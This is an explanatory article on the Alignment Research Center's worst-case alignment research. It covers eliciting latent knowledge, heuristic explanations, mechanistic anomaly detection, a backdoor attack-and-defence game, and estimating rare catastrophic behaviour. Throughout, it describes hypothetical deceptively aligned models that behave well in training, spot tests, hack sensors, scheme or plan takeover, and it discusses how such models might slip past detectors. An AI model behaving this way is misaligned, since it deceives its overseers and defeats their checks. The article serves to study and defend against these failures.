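# Mark Xu's case for ARC's worst-case approach to AI alignment

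## Xu, ARC and the argument for worst-case methods

Mark Xu is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people building them intend. He did his main research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that Paul Christiano runs, and co-wrote two texts there that shaped its agenda. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, even where humans cannot check the answer. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) described a kind of mathematical reasoning, weaker than proof, that ARC hopes to apply to that problem. Xu defended this programme at length in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan.

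In May 2025, Xu's forum profile still described him as doing alignment research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). By September 2026, ARC's staff page listed five full-time researchers, not including Xu. His arguments for ARC's strategy date mostly from 2021 to 2024.

### What a clean test record leaves open

The argument starts from a limit on testing. A model that behaves well in all of ten thousand tests may have the goals its developer wanted, or it may be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training because it is waiting for a chance to pursue other goals. Xu described such a model to Filan as an AI that keeps checking whether it could get away with murder. In training it never could, so nothing bad happens until it meets a situation after release where it can.

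Both models leave the same record, so the developer cannot use it to tell which one they have. More tests help only if the model mistakes one for a real opportunity, and a model that is good at recognising tests would not act on the new ones either.

None of this shows that any actual model is waiting. Xu and his co-authors' conclusion about methods also depends on a second premise, about timing. In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues worry that an alignment technique that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to invent another. Clear warnings might come only when the danger is already close. So they want techniques that work regardless of how large models become or what they learn.

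The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turns this wish into a rule for research. Its researchers are dissatisfied with an algorithm if they can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down". Under this worst-case approach, they reject the algorithm without waiting to observe the failure. The story has to be logically consistent and physically possible, but nobody has to show that it is likely.

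The weakest part of the argument is the step from the premises to the rule. If tests cannot distinguish two kinds of model, researchers could look for an algorithm that handles both, or for different evidence about which kind training tends to produce. Christiano and colleagues grant that the problems they work on may never arise. Their argument gives a good reason for somebody to prepare for the bad case, but a much weaker reason for the whole field to do so. ARC expects to combine theory with experiments in the long run.

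### The diamond in the vault

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) turns the worry into a problem people can work on. In the 2021 report's toy scenario, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for the owners to operate. The AI relies on a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People rate samples of predicted footage, and the AI carries out actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

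Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief swap it for a convincing fake or hack the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The footage looks the same either way, so the ratings are the same. Extra cameras make such tricks harder but not impossible. Christiano and colleagues also disliked the idea of owners installing more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

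If the predictor correctly forecasts that a hacked camera will show a diamond, its calculation must account for the hack in some form. In that limited sense the model "knows" that the diamond is gone, and ELK is the problem of extracting that knowledge.

The obvious approach is to attach a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, to the network and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The training examples come from easy cases, where people are sure of the answer. But two different reporters would answer all of these examples correctly. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage, and outputs that. In the easy cases the person's belief is correct, so the two reporters always agree. They give different answers when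 the footage would fool a person, which is when the owners need the reporter.

Human error makes the problem worse. If a labeller gets one example wrong, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and fits the labels perfectly, while the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly. Scott Alexander makes the same point about an ordinary chatbot in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). Grading its answers as true or false may teach it to say what the grader believes, and a single wrong grade makes that rule fit the data better than "tell the truth" does.

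### Builder and breaker

ARC's researchers approach ELK as a game between two roles. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The builder must then either show that the situation makes no sense or make a new proposal.

The breaker won the first round with the human simulator. In the report by Christiano and colleagues, the builder next proposes having a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the examples. Since this operator knows what really happened, a reporter that copies the onlookers' beliefs now gets answers wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. It catches every trick a human operator could think up, but misses an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

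So the builder brings in AI assistants to help people understand more. But training automatically adjusts a network, step by step, to improve its predictions, and learning facts this way may take far less computation than any process that also has to explain them to people. The vault's AI could then exploit facts that no process could have explained to people with the same amount of computation.

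The breaker's counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, has the information to answer it correctly and still gives an unambiguously wrong answer.

In January and February 2022, ARC opened the game to the public. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. To earn a prize, a proposal had to get past every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then answered the main families of proposals with counterexamples.

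Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to penalise any reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. For example, a thief might put a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the room with the diamond in place. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second and a quarter on the third. By the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video, and a viewer sees nothing odd. Hardly anything in the world has changed since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers for both, while the human simulator's answer jumps from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe".

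ARC's counterexample is a predictor that represents the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a stored sentence but reverses its meaning. An honest reporter's answers must then change abruptly in response to a small change in the predictor, so the penalty may well favour the human simulator. The proposal therefore fails without anyone having trained a network to test it.

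This example also shows why the method is questionable. Under its rule, ARC could reject the idea just because networks might store their knowledge as lists of sentences, without showing that real ones do. If trained networks turn out to represent the world smoothly, ARC will have rejected an idea that might have worked. ARC admits that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. In return, researchers can go through many ideas quickly on paper.

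That reply is about the pace of research, and it leaves open whether the discarded ideas were any good. Christiano and colleagues have a better reply for some cases. They often assume a very tidy predictor, and they point out that it would be strange for a training method to succeed on messy real networks and fail on a tidy one. This is persuasive when a proposal is supposed to work for any predictor, but weak against a proposal like Marks's, which depends on a property that real networks may have and the imagined one lacks.

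### Explanations that a program can use

According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC has since dropped most of the approaches in the 2021 report. Its main hope now is to ask why a model produced a given result. Xu told Filan that the hacked camera and the waiting model may be more alike than alignment researchers usually assume, because in both cases a different mechanism produces the model's choices than in training. To use that idea, ARC needs a formal account of what it means for a computation to do something for a reason.

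ARC's candidate is the heuristic explanation, or heuristic argument, which is a formal argument for why a computation behaves as it does. It is weaker than a proof and can be revised. A heuristic estimator is a procedure that takes the computation and such an explanation and returns a best guess about the output. ARC wants to use the two to flag results produced for unfamiliar reasons and to estimate the chance of failures too rare to show up in tests.

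The estimator needs a starting guess, which it gets from the presumption of independence. It treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation, so its default guess for the average of a product is the product of the averages, $\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$.

A small example shows how an explanation changes the guess. Take a quantity $X$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the computation squares it. The estimator treats the square as a product of two unrelated things and guesses $0 \times 0 = 0$. This has to be wrong, since a square is never negative and $X$ is not always 0. Now someone supplies an argument: the two factors are the same quantity, and that quantity has variance 1. The estimator adds the missing term,

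$$\mathbb{E}[X^2] = \mathbb{E}[X]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X) = 0 + 1 = 1,$$

and the answer is now exact. If the computation squares the result again, the same thing happens one level up. The estimator guesses $1 \times 1 = 1$. If $X$ follows a bell curve, the true average is 3, because $X^2$ has a variance of 2 that nobody has mentioned yet. Xu's picture of a whole network is this process repeated through every layer. It begins with averages alone, and arguments then point out which correlations to keep track of.

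Mathematicians often reason this way. The 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues gives the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number up to $N$ is prime with probability of roughly $1/\ln N$, so if whether $x$ is prime is unrelated to whether $x+2$ is, there should be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs. But the two are related. When $x$ is an odd prime, for instance, $x+2$ is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. That estimate is completely wrong, but noticing that one of any two consecutive numbers is even is enough to correct it.

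A program that checks proofs has three possible outputs: proved, disproved, or no verdict. A heuristic estimator always outputs a number, even with no arguments, and it has to accept several arguments together because a later one may undercut an earlier one. Unlike a proof, its estimate does not provide certainty, and a valid argument can even move it further from the truth for a while.

Heuristic arguments can be used in more cases than proofs. Filan brought up the example of a ball rolling down a ramp. In a simulation that tracks every particle, Xu said, the only way to prove how fast the ball is going at the bottom is basically to run the entire simulation. An argument from conservation of energy gives a good guess in a few lines, and if there is a strong wind, someone can add a further argument to account for it.

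Building an estimator that behaves sensibly is hard. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each either 0 or 1 and nobody can prove more than that. Exactly one of the four possible combinations is true, so their estimates should add up to 1. An estimator that always takes the midpoint of the lowest and highest provable values gives each combination ½, for a total of 2. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, including that its estimates add up correctly, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator that had all six.

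Hilton (2026) has since reported progress on a restricted case, simple untrained networks with random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton estimates the average output of these networks without running them. When the networks are wide, the estimates are more accurate than those obtained by running the networks on samples. Hilton expects trained networks to be much harder.

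Someone could also mislead an estimator by selecting which arguments to show it. Xu's example is a long sum whose terms are positive or negative in no apparent pattern. The default guess is 0, but a person who points out only the positive terms can keep raising it. His remedy is to show the estimator everything the searcher looked at, including the discarded terms. The searcher does not know a term's sign before looking, so if the default guess was sound, each new term is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. Filan suggested that this might be circular, because if an AI does the searching, the check on AI relies on an AI. Xu replied that it was not very clear to him how this would turn out.

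Much work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, aims at descriptions that a person can read, such as "this part detects curves". A heuristic explanation is meant for a program to use, so no human needs to be able to follow it. Xu also wanted it to contain no measurements. Related methods, such as causal scrubbing from the AI safety group Redwood Research, let researchers measure part of a network's behaviour and reason about the rest. But Xu said that if such methods worked, ARC would just call them heuristic arguments.

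He was less flexible about scope. He told Filan that a neural network is one more computation that someone can define formally, and that he wanted estimators for "literally all computational objects". The worst-case approach leads him to this requirement. If the method worked only for networks in which single neurons stand for recognisable concepts, a breaker could rule it out by describing a model without that feature, much as ARC did with the predictor made of sentences. A breaker couldn't rule out a method that covers every computation in this way.

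The Alignment Research Center's approach depends heavily on the claim that every behaviour a model could have can be explained. ARC accepts that counterexamples could be obstacles. Xu gave the whole plan about a one in seven chance of success, and he thought the hardest part would be defining explanations in such a way that anyone could find them.

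## Detecting when a model succeeds for an unfamiliar reason

The first thing Xu hoped to do with the explanations ARC wants was mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which means flagging an output that a model produced for a different reason than its outputs in a trusted data set.

Xu introduced the idea to Filan with the example of a widget factory. The owner can't list everything that might be wrong with a widget but knows that the average one is fine. So the factory measures each widget and throws out any that is a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. An AI system's output can pass every measurement and still be bad, as footage from a hacked camera can, so he wanted to compare the reasoning behind the outputs.

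This differs from looking for strange inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post on joint work by Christiano and Xu, points out that a model may handle an odd input in its usual way, or an ordinary input in a new way, and only the second is an anomaly in this sense.

Xu hoped that one such method would deal with both deceptive alignment and ELK, since the waiting model's betrayal and the hacked camera's picture both come from a mechanism that was not active in training. A method that detects this change doesn't need a definition of deception or hacking. Xu thought this might be easier than looking for either of them directly, but he was unsure ("maybe not, who knows?").

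When a case is flagged, the developer would take the system offline and retrain it on that case. ARC concedes in its post that this may not be enough when the stakes are high, because even a short shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

### The model that waits for day 50

Filan doubted that bad behaviour always has a new mechanism. He imagined a model that goes through the same plan every day: play nice until day 50, then take over the world. It then checks the date and does whatever the plan has for that day. The model follows the same procedure on day 50 as on day 3, so it isn't obvious that anything anomalous has happened.

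Xu answered by asking what an explanation of the model's good record would have to contain. The program has a branch that leads to murder, so the explanation has to include the reason the model never took it. If training stopped at day 40, the reason is that the check "is it before day 50?" came out true every time. On day 50 the check comes out false, so that step of the explanation fails and the detector raises a flag, without having to work out what the other branch does.

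The rule flags anything that was constant in training and then changes. Xu recognized that this would cause false alarms. For example, a model trained only on dates before 2023 would set off the alarm in 2024 when it read the current date.

### Rare events and new situations

How much this matters depends on how fast the world changes, so Xu divided MAD into two problems. In the in-distribution problem, new inputs come from the same source as the training data. For example, a model might defect once in a billion inputs and never in a million trusted examples. The detector lists every mechanism at work in those examples and flags any input that uses another one, including the input where the model defects. A harmless mechanism that occurs much more often than once in a million inputs will already be on the list, so Xu put the false alarm rate at around one in a million. More data would lower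 it.

This estimate works for one rare mechanism at a time. If a model has very many of them, the false alarms add up. ARC's post gives the extreme example of a model whose predictions depend on a billion equally important kinds of object permanence. Each kind is then as rare as tampering might be, so the detector can't distinguish it from tampering. ARC considered such failures mild and manageable.

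People could inspect each flagged case and add the harmless ones to the list. This is workable if things change slowly and nobody needs the AI to do anything very new. Xu thought that solving only this problem would handle some or all of deceptive alignment but produce a version of ELK that was "not that useful".

In the out-of-distribution problem, the AI has to respond to something new. Some new inputs are harmless, such as when a model that has learned to add uses the same method on larger numbers than it has seen. Filan suggested a harder case, in which an AI in charge of the Russian army has to think through a problem it has never faced when part of the army mutinies. At a very general level it is still reasoning as before, but the same is true of a model that was always waiting to take over.

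Xu called this "an extremely valid objection" and gave his own version. If a meteor is heading for Earth, people want the AI to do something wild to deflect it and don't want it to notice that everybody is distracted and start a rebellion, but both behaviors would be new.

### Two sensors and five levers

Xu proposed checking only the last link, from the diamond to the picture of it. He wanted the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason" but allowed it to be there "for any reason". The AI might build a wall to protect it or, in Filan's example, beat the devil at chess. The diamond stands for people who are alive and well, whom an AI might have to protect in ways nobody has tried. Xu said the main risk was that this distinction might not make sense, and he sketched a way in which it could.

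Take two sensors, a camera that looks for a diamond and a scale that checks for a diamond's weight. In training the diamond is there half the time, so each sensor is on half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would be on in $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 25\%$ of cases. In fact both are on in 50%. Writing $C$ and $S$ for the two readings, with 1 for on and 0 for off, the gap is their covariance:

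$$\mathrm{Cov}(C,S) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac14.$$

The diamond accounts for all of the covariance between the two sensors. Let $D$ be 1 when the diamond is there and 0 when it isn't. The variance of $D$ is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, and if both sensors copy $D$, their covariance is also $\tfrac14$.

Real sensors also misfire occasionally, but suppose both misfired together in only one training case in a million. Xu asked for an explanation that covers about 99.9% of the variation in the model's behaviour during training. An explanation can leave out the step "if both sensors misfire together, both are on" and still meet that standard. It has to keep the step that leads from the diamond to both readings, because almost all of that behaviour depends on it.

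On a new input where both sensors are on, the detector looks for an explanation that covers 99.9% of training but doesn't account for this result. If the AI has tampered with both sensors, the explanation with the misfire step removed fits that description, so the detector flags the input.

ARC doesn't have to specify which reasons are bad, as long as it is confident that together they accounted for less than, say, 0.1% of the training behaviour. The good reasons alone then meet the standard, so if they fail to account for a new result, the detector will find the failure. But the explanation has to be divisible into separate steps, like the terms of a sum. If someone could exclude individual cases at will, they could exclude any new case, and the detector would flag everything.

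Someone reasoning this way accepts that the camera is on and that the scale is on, but doesn't conclude that both are on. Xu admitted that this sounds absurd. An ordinary probability distribution would force the conclusion, and he gave this as one reason ARC's estimators could not be ordinary probability distributions.

The method so far would also flag good plans. Suppose robbers never appeared in training, and now one does. The AI can pull any of five levers, at $1 each. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth turns on the first sensor, and the fifth turns on the second. Hacking the sensors with the last two levers costs $2 and building the wall costs $3, so a search for the cheapest plan that turns both sensors on will choose the hack. Neither plan occurred in training, so a simple detector flags both.

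Xu's remedy was to add a second condition, that the explanation must also account for each sensor separately on the new input, by any mechanism. For the wall, this means including the step "the wall stops the robber, so the diamond is there". The explanation already had to include the step from the diamond to both readings, so it now implies that both sensors are on, and the detector accepts the plan. For the hack, the explanation must include "lever 4 turns on the first sensor" and "lever 5 turns on the second", but it can still leave out their joint effect. It therefore doesn't have to imply that both sensors are on, so the detector rejects the plan.

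Filan objected that if the AI is good at getting what it wants, then "the AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond" is a single cause of both readings, much as the diamond is. Xu replied that an explanation has to be more detailed than that and follow the particular steps by which the action works. He called this area "a bit confusing" and found it simpler to consider a model that only predicts and has no aims of its own, though he said this assumption was unrealistic in many cases.

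### Better sensors and clean data

Filan also worried that an AI that makes people healthier or electronics more reliable would make the sensors, including human observers, more accurate, which would change how their readings correlate. Xu's fallback was a world in which AI only protects people, and people design all new sensors themselves. They could still ask for a strawberry or some iron to appear "for the normal reason", but Xu didn't see how they could ask for a better camera.

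The owners of the vault would have to add new sensors gradually. If they add a sixth camera to five old ones, the AI ignores the new one until they have collected a new trusted data set, using the first five to check the labels. Xu mostly considered this outside the scope of his current work.

The method depends on a trusted set in which nothing bad happened, which is hard to confirm if the AI was always trying to make things look good. Xu suggested starting from a network with random weights, which can't carry out a coherent plan and so can't have hacked the sensors. Researchers could then ask whether the diamond appears for the same reason under a later, cleverer version. He added that he didn't quite know what was going on there.

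This is the least developed of his answers, and the others depend on it. If a training set contains a thousand successful hacks, hacking becomes one of the normal reasons for success. Xu told Filan that MAD would most likely achieve nothing, but that if it solved the in-distribution problem, it would probably solve the other too.

### A game with backdoors

A year later, Xu and three co-authors turned part of the problem into mathematics. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on a secret trigger. Their game has an attacker and a defender:

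1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a function $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks an input $x^*$ from that source. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second function $f^*$, which disagrees with $f$ on $x^*$ but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must tell which.

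The random choice in the second step makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original.

A defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the attacker's class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters.

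The defender wins by training many new predictors and taking a majority vote. Each predictor is trained on a sample of roughly $1/(5\varepsilon)$ answers from the suspect function. A sample this small usually contains none of the inputs on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree, and in that case the predictor errs with probability at most about $5d\varepsilon$. If the majority vote contradicts the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger.

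When the defender has limited time, the same defence works for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn. But Christiano and colleagues also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defender can do noticeably better than chance against circuits in general, which can express about as much as neural networks. The attacker changes the circuit's answer on a single input and then obfuscates the circuit, rewriting it so that no fast procedure can find the change.

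A third result comes closest to what Xu wanted from MAD. A decision tree computes its output by checking one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, only a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them reach any given leaf at depth $k$, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a deep leaf. The defender flags the given input if the leaf it reaches is at an unusual depth. This takes no longer than running the tree once, requires no retraining, and uses the way the tree computes its output.

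This idea is hard to extend. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor in which every gate receives each combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so a search for unusual activity at individual gates finds nothing.

Xu and his co-authors meant the backdoor to represent deceptive alignment. The original function corresponds to a cooperative model, the altered one to a deceptive model, and the trigger to a real opportunity. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that $\varepsilon$ should be small in this case, because training would reveal and remove frequent bad behaviour. A small $\varepsilon$ seems to favour the defender.

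The winning strategy probably doesn't carry over to deceptive models, though. It works because retraining on a few random examples is likely to miss a random trigger, but a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is in a test. And if ordinary training produced one deceptive model, the same training may produce another.

The impossibility result carries over better, although nobody expects training to invent cryptographic obfuscation. Under worst-case assumptions, no fast method can catch every backdoor from the finished network and the input alone. Xu wants to cover every computation, so the detector would need help, which ARC suggests could come from the training process. The attacker in the proof uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily find the trigger. ARC's more recent plan begins by monitoring training to pick up structure as the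 model acquires it.

### False alarms and lifelong schemers

ARC also directs readers to a critique by David Matolcsi, who was a researcher there from October 2023 to January 2025. His main complaint is that MAD would raise too many false alarms. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots for the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond drops back into place. It is unclear whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. Others at ARC agreed that something this strange could set off a false alarm. Matolcsi expected one whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar drill, but added that the disagreement was hard to make precise while there was no algorithm to discuss.

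To avoid such arguments, ARC often assumed an easier case with a slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one. An anomaly is then any answer where the fast model differs from the slow one, and the task is to detect it without running the slow model. Matolcsi thought even this was hopeless in the worst case. For example, the fast model might be a strong chess program and the slow one an exhaustive search through all possible games. They often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching their inner workings to explain why.

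Matolcsi also had doubts about Xu's two-sensor idea, which is meant to let the nanobots through. An AI might hire people to tamper with both sensors. Removing half of a lever plan leaves one sensor hacked and one intact, so they disagree, but removing the hiring leaves both intact, so they agree. ARC hoped to remove later steps instead, such as what the hired people do to each sensor, but Matolcsi never understood how that would work. This problem is close to Filan's worry about the AI's wishes as a common cause, which Xu hadn't resolved either.

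Matolcsi also described an honest AI that defends both cameras against a robber trying to hack them. If half of its defence were removed, one camera would show the truth and the other a fake, so the detector would flag a good plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

Matolcsi's objection about deceptive alignment concerns a model that schemed throughout training. It always does whatever will gain it the most power in the long run. In training that meant being helpful, and one day it means betrayal, so the reason is the same both times. Xu's treatment of the day-50 model suggests an answer: an explanation of the good record must include the fact that the model always calculated that helping would gain it the most power, and on the day of the betrayal it calculates otherwise. But Matolcsi added that such a model might already have done small, unnoticed harm in training. Its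 calculations would then have sometimes favoured harm, so the betrayal would not break a constant pattern that the detector could find.

ARC therefore faces a difficult choice about how broadly to define "the usual reason". A narrow definition catches more schemers but also flags the calendar, while a broad one misses the betrayal. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi considered false alarms one of his most serious objections, though Christiano still thought ARC could overcome them. Xu's list of forum posts in May 2025 contained no answer.

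### Tests on "quirky" models

Other researchers have tried simpler detectors on real language models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. They then tested whether a detector trained only on Alice's easy questions could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions.

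Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made this harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They suspected that detectors were responding only to the name, so they used 16 names of each kind and tested on names that weren't in the trusted set. They tried a range of detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A typical detector records the network's internal activity on trusted questions and measures how far the activity on a new case is from the average.

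Their score is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob case as more suspicious than a random Alice case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are averages over detectors for three of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On addition, the best detectors scored 1.00 for both models. On the other two tasks, Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, yet the average detector did no better than guessing. Among detectors that used only trusted data, the best averaged 0.85 across tasks for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods may serve as weak detectors but warned that their performance on real tasks could be no better than guessing.

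None of these detectors uses a heuristic explanation, so their scores are evidence about the simple alternatives to ARC's method. Xu had told Filan that existing alternatives worked well enough to make progress on MAD hard to measure. These results support that claim for arithmetic, where the simple detectors left almost no room for improvement, but a better method could score much higher on the tasks where they failed.

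## Estimating catastrophes too rare to appear in tests

Low probability estimation (LPE) means estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in samples, so that developers can make it rarer before release. LPE would give an earlier warning than an anomaly detector, which flags a suspicious output only after the model has produced it. Xu argued for LPE in September 2024 in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which describes joint work with seven colleagues.

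### The engineering assistant

Xu's example is a powerful AI that reads a project description and suggests an action. It must never suggest, for example, an action that creates a doomsday device. He calls a behaviour catastrophic only if it must not happen even once. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian doesn't.

He assumes that the developers have a catastrophe detector, a procedure that judges whether a proposed action would be catastrophic. They can use it in training, but running it on every later suggestion would cost too much. Write $M(x)$ for the action the assistant suggests for project $x$, $C$ for the detector's verdict (1 for a catastrophe, 0 otherwise) and $D$ for the source of projects. The quantity to estimate is

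$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big].$$

The usual protection is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developers train the model on them until it stops. If the red team tries a million inputs and finds no misbehaviour, the developers have nothing to train on, and the true rate of misbehaviour could be one in ten million or one in a trillion. Users may later try things the red team never thought of, and a deceptively aligned model may recognise the tests and behave well during them.

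Xu proposes treating the red team as a random process that generates inputs, and estimating how likely it is to succeed even if it never has. A deceptive model that is very good at spotting tests will still occasionally mistake one for a real opportunity. Suppose this happens once in ten billion tests. The red team would probably never see it, but an honest model should act catastrophically far less often still, because catastrophic actions are too complicated to take by accident. A rough estimate is therefore enough if it reveals that the model would cause a catastrophe on purpose under some conditions.

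Xu also found this problem cleaner than ELK, because a probability is a well-defined number, while "the diamond is in the room" is an informal idea. Estimating small probabilities might also help with the vault. Even a skilled robber might get caught tampering once in a trillion attempts, so the owners could train the AI, without any examples of sophisticated tampering, to lower the estimated chance of detectable tampering.

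Estimating the probability of a catastrophe without an input that causes one requires looking inside the network. Suppose the detector flags an action only if it scores too high on 20 measures at once. For each measure, researchers find a feature inside the assistant that raises the score and is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is $(1/100)^{20}=10^{-40}$. Developers could then adjust the network to lower this estimate.

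### Following activations through the layers

Xu treats the assistant and the detector as one large network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe. Its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, vary with the input in ways too complicated to write down exactly. So the estimator uses a simplified description of how they vary at one layer to calculate a similar description for the next, and uses the final description to estimate the probability that the network outputs 1.

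The simplest description is a list of particular inputs. The estimator runs them all and counts the catastrophes. The count is exact, but it includes a catastrophe only if an input that causes it is already on the list.

Xu's first real method assumes that each layer's activations follow a multidimensional bell curve, so the estimator needs only their averages and covariances. Developers could search for the bell-curve distribution of inputs that has the highest estimated risk, then train the model to lower that risk.

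However, networks contain steps that turn a bell curve into something else. A common one replaces every negative number with 0. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the true chance of an output above 4 is about 3 in 100,000. The estimator replaces the output's distribution with a bell curve that has the correct mean (0.40) and variance (0.34). This puts the chance at about 3 in 10 billion, which is too low by a factor of nearly 100,000.

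The second method describes the activations as a sum of features whose strengths vary independently. It resembles the sparse autoencoder, a tool interpretability researchers use to break activations into features. They normally train it on samples, which would contain no catastrophes. Xu's version instead calculates each layer's features from the description of the layer before, so in principle very rare events can influence the result. But the calculation still favours features that describe typical activations well. A "lethality" feature could be very useful for predicting catastrophes but almost useless otherwise, so the method might leave it out. Xu considered finding a better objective for choosing features one of the major open questions.

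He also thought the layer-by-layer framework was fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. The first is that the estimator can fail to detect that two layers do the same calculation. Thomas Read gave an example using a function $h$ so complicated that its outputs look like coin flips. One layer computes $h(x)$ and passes it on together with $x$. The next layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two values agree, which they always do. But the estimator's description of the first layer contains only $x$ and an apparently unrelated coin flip, so it puts the chance of agreement at ½.

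In Eric Neyman's example, a function has $N$ possible inputs, and there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them causes a catastrophe and a 50% chance that none does. If nobody can tell which, a reasonable estimate of the chance of catastrophe on a random input is $1/(2N)$. An estimator that considers only activations some real input could produce can't give an estimate above 0 until it finds the bad input. If it also considers impossible activations, it wrongly predicts failures in networks that check their own work, even when those checks never fail. Xu concluded that an estimator might have to keep track of general facts, such as averages and correlations, even if no distribution could have all of them.

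Even then, nobody can expect accurate estimates for every network, because the general problem is computationally intractable. Xu used logical formulas to illustrate what might still be possible. Each formula has $k$ clauses, and each clause joins three variables with "or". Randomly setting the variables to true or false satisfies a given clause with probability 7/8, so the default guess for the probability of satisfying the whole formula is $(7/8)^k$. This is the exact average for formulas picked at random, but the guess will be very poor if somebody selected the formula because many assignments satisfy it.

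Training selects a network in the same way, so treating its weights as random would give a terrible estimate. Xu's main hope was to start with that estimate anyway and update it during training, using the same information that changed the network. If the model learned to cause catastrophes deliberately, the estimator would have had access to the information that taught the model to do so.

### Objections and replies

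One forum commenter asked why the post didn't discuss certified robustness, a field that tries to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. A common technique in that field passes the lowest and highest possible values of each activation through the network, much as Xu passes a bell curve. The commenter had the impression that the resulting estimates are very weak.

Xu replied that the key difference is that ARC wants best guesses instead of guarantees. A guarantee has to allow for the possibility that all the errors point the same way. If a network adds up 100 numbers between −1 and 1, the total could be anything from −100 to 100. But if the numbers are unrelated and each average 0, the total will rarely be more than 20 from 0. Xu admitted that it is hard to know whether such estimates are reasonable, especially once developers train a model against them.

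The commenter also expected errors to build up with depth, and a detector that reasons for a long time has far more layers than the assistant it judges. Xu answered that a model's own reasoning doesn't get worse as it gets deeper, so something must be stabilising it, and the estimator would have to capture that effect. This is a reasonable hope, but whatever stabilises the real activations needn't correct an estimator that has already drifted to activations the model never produces.

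Read's example suggests that the estimator would need even more compute, because it has to follow correlations between layers as well as within them. The commenter calculated that doing this for every pair of layers would take about as much compute as training the model, and probably much more in practice. Xu replied that ARC's goal was roughly to "only pay costs that SGD had to pay" (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm). Training actively selects some correlations and leaves others more or less random. The estimator would track the selected ones and treat the rest as random, in the hope that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on their exact values.

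Missing even one important correlation can ruin an estimate. In the commenter's example, a model plans to rebel when somebody factors RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows. To avoid falling for a trick, it runs several checks first. Suppose there are five and each passes on one input in 1,000. If they were independent, the chance of all five passing would be

$$(10^{-3})^5=10^{-15}.$$

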